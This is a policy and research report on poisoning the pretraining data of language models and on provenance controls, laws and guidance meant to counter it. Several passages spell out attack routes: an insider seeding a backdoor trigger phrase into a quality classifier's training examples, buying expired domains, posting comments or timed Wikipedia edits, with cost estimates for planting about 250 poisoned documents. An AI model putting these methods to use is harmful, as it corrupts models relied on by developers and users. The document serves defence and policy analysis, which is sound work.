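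*Atlas* excludes physical attacks on the hardware and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. This may be acceptable for a customer who rents computers from a cloud company, but it is a bigger gap when the suspect is a developer that can open the machines in its own data centre.

Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted hardware. They let a developer prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines them with signed provenance. The provenance establishes which datasets the developer was allowed to use, and the proof shows which batches and updates it used.

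*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated proofs of training for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Checking a proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step on 16 images. At that rate, a thousand steps would take more than ten days. Marin's 32-billion-parameter language model needed roughly 190,000 steps with 8,192 text sequences each, so proofs of this kind are very far from covering pretraining.

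### What an authorised signer can still do

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto shift the problem from trusting the model to trusting whoever signs for it. An attacker who controls the signing system or the training environment can produce valid records for a poisoned training run. The attacker may be an employee. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance.

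The easiest fraud is to add documents to the archive before hashing it, then describe the result as the March crawl. The fourth check on the example attestation would catch this only if the crawl's operator signs its own files. For a private crawl, the same company signs both statements, so an insider with enough access could falsify both.

A subtler insider could tamper with the quality classifier without changing any file in the crawl. The insider could put the backdoor's trigger phrase in many of the positive training examples, so that a fastText classifier would give higher scores to pages containing it. The attestation would contain the classifier's correct hash, and an independent party who repeated the filtering would get the same corpus. Detecting the tampering would require an attestation for the classifier's training data and someone to examine that data.

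Requiring a second signature makes both frauds harder. An outside organisation could repeat the predictable parts of the pipeline using the crawl operator's files and sign only if its results match, except in borderline cases. The main drawbacks are the extra computation and the need to give an outsider access to the data, which many commercial developers would refuse.

A dishonest signer takes a greater risk than the author of a dishonest datasheet, because the log keeps the original statement with its date and the signer's identity, whereas an author can quietly correct a datasheet. If an investigation exposes the signer, anyone can search the log for every other corpus the same account approved.

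## What governments advise and require

Governments have published a lot of advice on protecting training data since the start of 2025, but there is no penalty for ignoring it. There are fewer binding rules, and most mainly serve other purposes, such as helping copyright owners or controlling what chatbots tell the public. A developer could follow any of the advice or laws below and still train on poisoned text.

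### Advice from security agencies

*AI Data Security* gives the most detailed advice on data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued it in May 2025 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, though parts are also for people who curate datasets or train large models.

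The agencies recommend a signed provenance database with an append-only ledger of changes, so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. The original dataset should carry a signature, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. Curators should attach a hash to every item they list, and users should check it at download and discard any item that fails. This can discard many harmless images, as with Conceptual Captions 3M. If the database fails its certificate check when a team opens it for a training run, the team should stop the run and audit the data.

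Data users should also "strongly consider" requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free from known compromised material. The word "known" makes this certification much weaker, because a supplier that has never checked for poisoned data could honestly sign it.

Web crawls have no trusted original to hash, so the agencies suggest accepting only what many websites agree on, though this does little against backdoors. If an organisation lacks the resources to vet crawled data, they do not recommend using it until a trust infrastructure exists. Such an organisation will probably use someone else's model, which was almost certainly trained on a crawl. The agencies suggest asking the model's developer for assurances about its data, but they also write that nobody can yet prescribe precise filtering methods for developers, and call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". Ideally, developers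 would also provide test results showing that their filters work, which may be the document's most useful request for pretraining data.

One recommendation now looks doubtful. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues published results later in 2025 suggesting that a bigger corpus is a much weaker defence than the agencies assumed.

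The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published broader guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025, for organisations that develop or deploy AI, and revised it in March 2026 with seven agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The revision added a section on quarantine, according to the change log (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, 2026). Under the guidance, organisations should hold outside data on isolated systems and scan it automatically for malicious content and poisoning before moving it to internal systems. They should also require an AI bill of materials from suppliers and put security duties in their contracts.

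This guidance explains unusually clearly that a matching hash verifies data against its source but does not detect changes made before publication. The guidance is less careful about how common attacks are. It cites "joint reporting on AI data security", apparently the May 2025 document, as confirming that adversaries are already poisoning training data. That document explains how attacks work and what they cost, and says in general terms that malicious actors use them, but it describes no actual case.

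### A record for every scraped page

On 31 January 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a voluntary code on AI security, citing data poisoning among its reasons (Regulation Tomorrow, *Government publishes new AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and implementation guide*, 2025). The code has 13 principles, and a company that adopts it must meet the provisions marked as required (National Law Review, *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*).

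Principle 8 of the code asks developers to document how they obtained public training data, because the data might have been poisoned. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm summary, gives the example of recording a scraped page's URL with the date and time. For the brake article, this record would let a developer find the page after somebody reports the comment, but it would not show what the page contained when it was scraped unless the developer also kept a copy or a hash. The code asks developers to publish hashes of the model's components, but not of scraped pages.

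DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* reports that 80% of respondents to the department's consultation endorsed the plan, and that support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The code has since become the basis of a European standard, EN 304 223, which the standards body ETSI issued in December 2025 (techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). Such a standard is binding only if a law or contract refers to it.

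### NIST's taxonomy and its unfinished controls

The US standards institute NIST provides the vocabulary that other agencies use. In March 2025 it published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and the defences against them, for anyone who designs or secures such systems (NIST, 2025). For web-scale data, NIST advises publishers to provide hashes and downloaders to check them. It also suggests filtering, but concedes that detecting poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

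NIST is turning the taxonomy into overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) planned five reports, including one for AI developers. It aimed to release the first drafts for comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The outline covers predictive systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It mentions "Provenance" and "Component Authenticity" only by name, in a list of controls that NIST might add.

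As of 20 October 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), listed nothing newer than that outline. NIST had renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The controls for developers, which matter most for pretraining, are still only a proposed use case.

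### The G7 list of ingredients

On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, intended for public and private organisations that develop or deploy AI. Agencies from all seven G7 countries developed the elements with the European Commission and describe them as non-mandatory.

The elements fall into seven groups, one of which covers the datasets used throughout a model's life. This group has ten fields: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship and licence. The provenance field should say where the data came from, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, and who created it, or how it was generated if it is synthetic. The dependency field lists the software used to make the dataset and should show whether the dataset derives largely from another. If FineWeb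 had a fault, for example, this would help a developer find the corpora built from it.

The hash field offers less protection than it appears to, because its example is a hash "over the dataset file". If the dataset is a list of image links, that hash protects the list but not the images, and split-view poisoning exploits this gap. No dataset field records whether anyone tested the data for poison, although a separate group of security fields can include data-level controls. The working group accepts that a bill of materials is not enough to secure the supply chain and has to feed into other tools.

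A developer can also follow government guidance on software bills of materials without listing any datasets. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published with 17 partners in July 2026, sets out what organisations should expect for software in general. It applies to AI software but adds no fields for AI, and it lets authors leave out files that are not code. Under the guidance, authors who leave a field empty should state whether they do not know the answer or are withholding it, and this rule would suit training data well.

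### Binding rules in the EU, California and China

The law in this area changed considerably in 2025 and 2026. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, which have sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. California's AB 2013 and China's rules for generative AI are already in force.

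| Rule | Applies from | Who must comply | Duty concerning training data | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | Providers of general-purpose models | Document the data for regulators; publish a summary; have a copyright policy | Since 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
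| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Providers of high-risk systems | Manage data quality and origin; take measures against poisoning | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher for most companies |
| California AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians and released or substantially changed since 2022 | Publish a high-level summary of the datasets | None in the law itself; the state could probably sue under its unfair competition law |
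| China's Interim Measures for generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Providers of services to the public in China | Use lawful sources; improve the data's accuracy and quality | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension, and penalties under other laws |

#### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses data poisoning most directly. It requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate their training data. Article 10 requires the provider to examine where the data came from and how it was prepared, and to make it as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Neither article concerns copyright. A company that sells hiring software could hash its data, filter it and test the result, and have a good claim to compliance even if a few hundred fluent poisoned documents remained in the data.

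These articles do not apply to a language model merely because it is large. If the hiring company builds on another developer's model, the training data may have been poisoned long before the company was involved, so the company has to rely on the developer's documentation. The Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk". Protecting the developer's servers helps stop an intruder from editing the prepared files, but it does not stop someone from posting poisoned text on a public web page that is later collected as training data.

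Article 53 covers general-purpose models directly. Providers must keep technical documentation that includes the type and provenance of the training data, how it was curated, and the measures used to detect unsuitable sources. The European Commission can request this documentation and evaluate the model, and since August 2026 it can impose fines. But the Act does not require a record of each document, and a developer without one could not tell the Commission which pages from the cycling club entered training.

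The public summary is mostly a tool for enforcing copyright. Under the Act's recitals, it should help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest to enforce their rights, and it should be comprehensive in scope without being technically detailed. The Commission's template, published in July 2025, calls for providers to name the large public datasets they used and to describe their licensed, user-supplied and synthetic data. For scraped data, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content collected. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A small club's website would probably not appear, and a summary could be complete and accurate even if the corpus were badly poisoned.

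CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act separately requires makers of digital products to prepare a bill of materials. That duty concerns software components, so it does not extend to training data. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following the G7 elements could help a company meet some of its duties under the AI Act. This seems right for the technical documentation, since the G7 elements and the Act's documentation requirements cover much of the same information.

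#### California

AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary covering twelve subjects, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, when the data was collected, and whether it includes copyrighted, licensed, personal or synthetic material. Developers must also say whether they cleaned or modified the data, but not whether anyone checked it for tampering. The law mainly serves copyright and consumer transparency. A developer can comply by describing general categories of sources, which are of little use to a security investigator.

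Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court at the end of December 2025. It argued that the law violates the US Constitution by forcing it to reveal trade secrets without compensation and to speak against its will. In March 2026 the judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. A US provenance law that required far more information than a general summary would face similar challenges.

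#### China

China's guidance gives the most specific numbers. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, TC260-003, on how providers can meet the Interim Measures. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and keeps most of that document's approach. The standard is formally a recommendation, but providers of services that can influence public opinion have strong reasons to follow it, because they must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

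Under the 2024 document, a provider should assess each source before collecting from it and avoid any source with more than 5% "illegal or unhealthy" content. It should check again after collection and apply the same limit before training. The provider should also keep records of what it collects itself, and must not take pages from sites whose robots.txt forbids it.

The finished corpus must then pass two sampling checks. People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Keyword searches or classifiers check at least 10% of the corpus, and 98% of that sample must pass.

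These limits are far too loose for a backdoor. A source of 10,000 documents that included 250 poisoned ones would be 2.5% bad, half the permitted level. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, the chance that a manual sample of 4,000 includes any of the 250 is

$$\frac{4{,}000 \times 250}{10^{10}} = 0.01\%$$

and even 160 bad items in the sample would be acceptable. The automated check would cover about 25 of the 250, but would have to recognise them. It is unlikely to, because it searches for content such as threats to state power, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A rare phrase followed by gibberish is none of these. The rules are mainly a form of content control. They could even make a corpus less reliable on political subjects, where an accurate account may count as illegal.

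### Proposals for frontier training data

None of these laws requires developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) to show where each training document came from. Several groups want to move towards such a requirement, for different reasons.

The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) proposes that everyone who develops, uses, maintains or secures AI should "Know Your Supplier", echoing banks' duty to know their customers. It also urges policymakers to consider data for uses beyond chatbots, such as transport safety and drug discovery. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) explores how supply and demand could each encourage AI bills of materials. It cites CISA's 2023 view that software bills of materials should include AI models and the data they depend on. Both proposals would mostly produce records of suppliers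 and datasets, and customers would do much of the checking.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way for outside inspectors to check how a model was trained. Processors would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights, and the developer would keep enough of its training data and settings to account for those weights. An inspector could then compare the fingerprints with the developer's records. Shavit designed the scheme to enforce future rules or treaties on large training runs, but it would also expose a developer that trained on documents missing from its declared corpus.

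The TRAIN Act, a bill that Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena the relevant training records from a developer if they believe in good faith that it used their work. Owners would see only the records about their own work, so they would find planted text only by accident.

A security duty could combine elements of all of these. Before training, the developer would deposit the corpus's Merkle root with a regulator, together with a list of sources and signed statements for each processing step. It would keep a record of each document for as long as anyone used the model. It would also report how many planted test documents its filters had caught, which is the kind of evidence the NSA and its partners want. The European Commission's AI Office already has inspection powers that could cover such records. In the United States, NIST writes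 guidance but does not inspect anyone, so Congress would have to assign inspections to another body.

An inspector should not rely on reading samples, which would almost certainly miss 250 documents in a corpus of 10 billion. A program that checks every document against the crawl operator's published hashes would find all 250 if an insider had added them after the crawl, but none if a stranger had posted them on a public page before it. The records would still make those documents easier to withdraw later.

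### Objections to a provenance duty

Storage and computing costs are a weak objection, because document records take less space than the text and hashing is quick. Staff time is harder to estimate, and old data may be impossible to document, as Mahari and colleagues' audit of fine-tuning datasets suggests. A law could let developers mark such data as unknown, as CISA's general guidance does, and apply the full duty only to new collections, but this would exempt years of old crawls from that duty.

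Developers have a better case on trade secrets. The choice and proportions of sources can give a company a real advantage, which is the central issue in xAI's lawsuit. Developers could publish the Merkle root, which need not reveal anything about the documents, and show the records only to the inspector. The AI Act already obliges regulators to protect confidential information. However, confidentiality rules do not prevent theft, and a regulator that held several companies' records would be an attractive target, as Mercor was. Inspecting the records on the developer's own premises would reduce that risk.

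The effect on open projects depends largely on who carries the duty. The builders of FineWeb and Dolma already publish more about their data than any commercial developer, but a small project may have nobody to deal with regulators. Limiting the duty to models above a threshold of computing power would exempt most open projects. The AI Act exempts most open-source models from the technical documentation requirement, but not from the public summary. Even with an exemption, a large developer that uses an open corpus would want assurances from the people who built it. Volunteers can truthfully state which crawl they used and which code they ran, so the law should require that. It should not require a guarantee that billions of web pages contain no malicious text, because nobody could honestly give one.

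The main security objection to publishing provenance is that it could help attackers choose targets. A list of a model's main domains shows which expired names to buy and which comment sections to target before the next crawl. The EU's public summary already discloses some of this. Secrecy would not help much with Common Crawl, whose index anyone can search, or with Wikipedia, which everybody assumes developers use. The mixing weights are more sensitive because they show where to plant a document so that the model would train on it several times. A developer could give the weights to a regulator in confidence and publish only the names of the sources. It could also delay publishing the names until it had finished collecting data for its next model. Copyright owners would object to the delay because they want to know about the use of their work as soon as possible.

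## How much protection provenance gives a web-scale corpus

A legal duty to keep provenance records makes sense only if the records protect somebody. Researchers and security agencies disagree about how much these records protect a corpus of web pages.

Sceptics of provenance point first to the anonymity of the web. *The German Commons* (2025), which introduces a corpus of openly licensed German text, objects to building open models on crawls partly because it is difficult to establish where web content came from. The NSA and its partners point out that a crawl has "no trusted curators" to notice a malicious edit. A few hundred documents may be enough for an attack, and a builder who could vouch for 99.99% of 10 billion documents would still have a million unaccounted for. Draganov and colleagues conclude from their fine-tuning experiments that defences applied to data "cannot be relied upon"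 against sophisticated poisoning, and they would put more effort into auditing the finished model.

Supporters of provenance claim only that it makes attacks harder and helps with recovery. Graf and colleagues want filters to account for whether strangers can post on a page. The NSA and its partners recommend signed records for finding the sources of malicious data. Reese and colleagues recommend careful data sourcing and provenance checks as two of several safeguards, since no single one is enough.

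Separating prevention from recovery resolves much of the dispute. The remaining question is whether to spend money on checking data or on checking models, and model checks are not dependable either. The programme that Reese and colleagues describe spent years on model checks, but its methods for inspecting a model's weights lost much of their effectiveness on large models. Their report calls traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models.

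*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested defences against poisoning in a system that looks up building regulations, not in pretraining. The most effective was a provenance check that excluded any document whose hash was not on an approved list, regardless of its content. No poisoned passage got through directly, but some poison entered through descriptions that the system had generated from the excluded documents. The check also could not distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment. A fresh web crawl consists largely of documents that nobody has approved, so the same check would exclude most of it.

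The evidence on recovery is also limited. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a tool that links training records to their sources, and tests whether those links help a model "unlearn" chosen authors. In a single run on one model, the links improved one measure of how well the model kept its other knowledge, but not another. Users also cannot add the links to an existing dataset.

### Which attackers each control stops

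The table shows how the main controls perform against five kinds of attacker. "Records" means the control doesn't stop the attack but helps an investigator later.

| Control | Domain buyer | Anonymous commenter | Editor of a trusted source | Vendor | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of each item, made at collection | Prevents later swaps | Misses | Misses | Misses | Prevents later changes |
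| Minimum age for new text | Misses a patient buyer | Prevents comments that moderators soon delete | Prevents most vandalism | Misses | Misses |
| Approved sources only | Prevents, unless the domain is on the list | Prevents only if the approved sites have no comments | Misses | Misses an approved vendor | Misses |
| Quality filters and deduplication | Prevents crude or copied text | Prevents crude or copied text | Prevents crude or copied text | Prevents crude or copied text | Misses text added afterwards |
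| Lineage record for each document | Records | Records the page, seldom the person | Records the account | Records the delivery | Records, unless the insider can edit the log |
| Attestation that an outsider has checked and co-signed | Records | Records | Records | Records who vouched | Prevents additions after the crawl |

Hashes and attestations work best against insiders, who need access that few people have, and worst against people who post comments, which almost anyone can do. Hashes block an attacker who buys $60 worth of expired domains from a published image list, but they don't stop one who posts comments, which can cost just as little. The supporters' claim that provenance removes the cheapest attacks is therefore only partly right.

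### Ten million false alarms

A builder might hope that an automatic detector would catch what these controls miss. Suppose a corpus has $N$ documents, $m$ of them poisoned, and the detector catches a fraction $r$ of the poisoned ones while wrongly flagging a fraction $f$ of the rest. The share of flagged documents that are really poisoned is

$$\frac{rm}{rm + f(N-m)}$$

Suppose a corpus of 10 billion documents, about the size of Dolma 3's web pool, contains 250 poisoned ones. A detector that catches all 250 and has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% also flags 10 million clean documents, so about one flag in 40,000 is correct. Common Crawl's whole archive is far larger than this example, at more than 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

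Reading the pages at a minute each would take one person about 83 working years, or a team of ten more than eight. A large company could hire more people, but they would have to stay alert through tens of thousands of harmless pages for each bad one, and be able to recognise it.

However, the builder could delete all 10 million flagged documents without reading them. This would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, and FineWeb's builders discarded more than half of their tokens after basic filtering. The false alarms that rule out manual review would therefore be no great obstacle to automatic deletion. The example's unrealistic assumption is the perfect detection rate, which nobody has demonstrated on fluent poisoned text.

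Provenance can make manual review practical again by shrinking $N$. If a report of one bad page leads investigators to a group of sites with a million documents, including all 250 poisoned ones, the same detector flags about 1,000 clean documents. About one in five flagged documents is poisoned, and one person could read all the flagged documents in three days.

### What a tenfold cut is worth

If each attempt costs $c$ and a fraction $p$ of attempts reach the corpus, getting $n$ documents in costs about

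$$C = \frac{nc}{p}$$

A control that cuts $p$ to a tenth means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same number of successes. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured, 250 successes take about 6,300 comments on suitable pages, so the control would raise that to 63,000. If a program can post a comment for a tenth of a cent (an assumed price), the attacker's cost rises from about $6 to $63, which is too little to deter anyone. If each comment needs a new verified account at an assumed 50 cents, the cost rises from $3,150 to $31,500. The same filter therefore adds far more to the attacker's cost where posting is expensive, which is a good reason for websites to require logins and limit how fast people can post, as Graf and colleagues suggest.

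Some attacks also have a deadline. To get 250 timed edits into an English Wikipedia dump, an attacker needs to make roughly 3,850 attempts within about a day. If the attacker needed 38,500 attempts, the attack would probably fail regardless of what each edit cost.

More attempts also mean more chances for somebody to notice. Suppose each comment has a one in 10,000 chance of leading someone to uncover the campaign. The chance of finishing undetected is

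$$0.9999^{6{,}300} \approx 53\%, \qquad 0.9999^{63{,}000} \approx 0.2\%$$

This benefit depends on lineage records, because uncovering part of a campaign helps little if the builder cannot find and remove the rest. It also depends on the chances being independent, but a clever attacker might vary the comments so that finding one does not expose the others.

The formula may understate what an attacker gains, because one set of comments in Common Crawl could reach every developer that uses the archive. Graf and colleagues also warn that speakers of smaller languages are more exposed, since an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of the text available in those languages.

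### Training only on sources somebody can vouch for

A developer could avoid the open web altogether. The best test of what the developer would lose comes from copyright research. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, government documents, old books and code. Filtering and deduplication reduced it to 1.8 terabytes and 234 million documents, or roughly 460 billion tokens at the paper's ratio of bytes to tokens.

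The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion, by repeating much of the text. The table compares them with models of similar size trained on unlicensed web text. MMLU consists of exam questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval consists of programming problems, with ten tries at each.

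| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| MPT-7B | 1 trillion | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
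| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

With equal amounts of training, Comma roughly matches its older rivals on average. It does better on code and much worse on tests about everyday scenes, perhaps because openly licensed text includes few personal blogs and hobby sites. In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of the data, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on their own corpus averaged 40.8 over seven tests, compared with 43.7 for FineWeb and 37.6 for the best earlier corpus of open text.

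The gap to Qwen3, a 2025 model, is much wider. Kandpal and colleagues caution that models whose training budgets differ by a factor of 18 or 36 cannot be compared fairly. But such large budgets are also hard to match. Recent documented models train on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, according to *Common Corpus* (2025), and the filtered Common Pile has about 1.3% of the upper figure. Training the two-trillion-token Comma already meant repeating some sources up to 16 times, and Kandpal and colleagues suspect that this much repetition hurt its performance.

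An open licence also doesn't show that text is trustworthy. About 43% of Comma's main training mix comes from places where almost anyone can write: Stack Exchange, GitHub code and discussions, wikis, a chat archive and a recipe site. Stack Exchange is repeated six times per trillion training tokens, so 42 poisoned answers would give 252 exposures. The news sources include Iran's semi-official Tasnim News Agency, which publishes under an open licence.

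The team was stricter about web pages. It checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those whose entire content had a suitable licence. A security review could use the same method to check who can publish on each site.

Dropping the user-written sources and all the web pages would leave about 330 billion tokens, half of them from patents. No one seems to have trained a model on only those tokens. They would include almost no code and little conversation, so a model trained on them would probably be a much weaker assistant than Comma.

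Later projects have improved the performance of models trained on openly licensed data more than the security of that data. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 211 billion tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on it for 300 billion tokens performed nearly as well as one trained on DCLM. But some of that performance comes from machine-written exercises, and some of the corpus's web pages qualified because they included a phrase such as "CC-BY-SA", which an attacker could also add to a page.

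*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that was trained on the Common Pile and beat other openly licensed models of its size. Its final training stage drew 70% of its text from Wikipedia and related sites, so a poisoned edit there would appear late in training and be heavily weighted. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) contains 36 billion Dutch tokens found in no other pretraining corpus, along with 207 billion tokens of English and 232 billion of code. Even with its German and Danish text, the corpus totals less than 4% of 14 trillion tokens.

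### Using only old archives

Another way to exclude today's attackers is to train only on text written before anyone had a reason to poison training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model built for historians and trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. It answered 43.3% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B and 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about a fifth of TypewriterLM's size. Some of the gap arises because the questions use modern wording and cover subjects unknown in 1913.

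Scans of old books can also contain later additions, so a book's publication date doesn't show when its file was last changed. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from the scans. Talkie-1930, another historical model, correctly identified who was US president in 1936 despite its 1930 cutoff. No one planted that information, but anyone able to edit the scanned text could have added something worse.

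A cutoff a few years ago would be more practical. Other researchers have trained families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, mainly to test financial forecasts without hindsight, though the largest has only 4 billion parameters. An old Common Crawl archive contains plenty of spam and propaganda, but nobody can add a comment to it undetected now if someone recorded its hash at the time.

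Training only on old text leaves a model with outdated knowledge and less text to learn from. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. A developer could compromise by taking most of its text from old archives and running the expensive checks only on recent pages. Letting the model search the web would give it current facts, but would also let attackers influence it without altering the training data.

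### What laboratories disclose, and how to test it

Kandpal and colleagues released their raw and filtered text, their code and the filter settings for each source. Anyone can search the corpus for a suspicious phrase or run a test document through the same filters. The filters check for scanning errors, toxic language and personal details, among other things, but none was designed to detect poisoned text.

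Commercial laboratories have disclosed much less. The fullest accounts cited here followed accidents. Anthropic described the research transcripts that affected Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described its goblin problem. Outsiders can see Anthropic's canary strings, but these protect only against files that their authors have marked. Neither account gives the share of planted documents that the company's filters catch, or the time the company would need to recall a poisoned source.

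An outsider could test part of this with harmless planted documents:

1. Invent 20 facts, such as the catalogue numbers of museum lamps that do not exist, and publish a hash of the list so that nobody can alter it later.
2. Put each fact on several dozen differently worded pages, using only sites whose owners agree. Some facts should appear in articles, others in comments, and others on domains that have recently changed hands.
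3. Check the server logs to see which crawlers fetched the pages, then take the pages down.
4. When a new model comes out, turn off its web search and ask it to pick each number from ten choices.

A model that guesses would get two right on average, and would get seven or more right only about 0.2% of the time. If the service reveals the probabilities behind the model's words, the tester can use a more sensitive measure. Luo and colleagues calculate how surprising a model finds a sentence, in bits per byte of text:

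$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\ln P(\text{sentence})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

They used it to check whether historical models had learned about events after their cutoffs. Here, the model should assign a higher probability to the planted number than to decoys that the tester never published.

A high score would show that planted text had got through the whole pipeline. A low score would be harder to interpret, since the filters may have removed the pages or the model may not have memorised them. Comparing the groups helps to distinguish these explanations. If a model reproduces the facts from articles but not those from comments, and the developer's crawler fetched both, the developer probably removes comments.

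A test with the laboratory's cooperation would be quicker and clearer. An outside auditor could count how many planted documents pass through the laboratory's filters, then time its recall drill. The laboratory could publish both results without revealing its sources or how it weights them.
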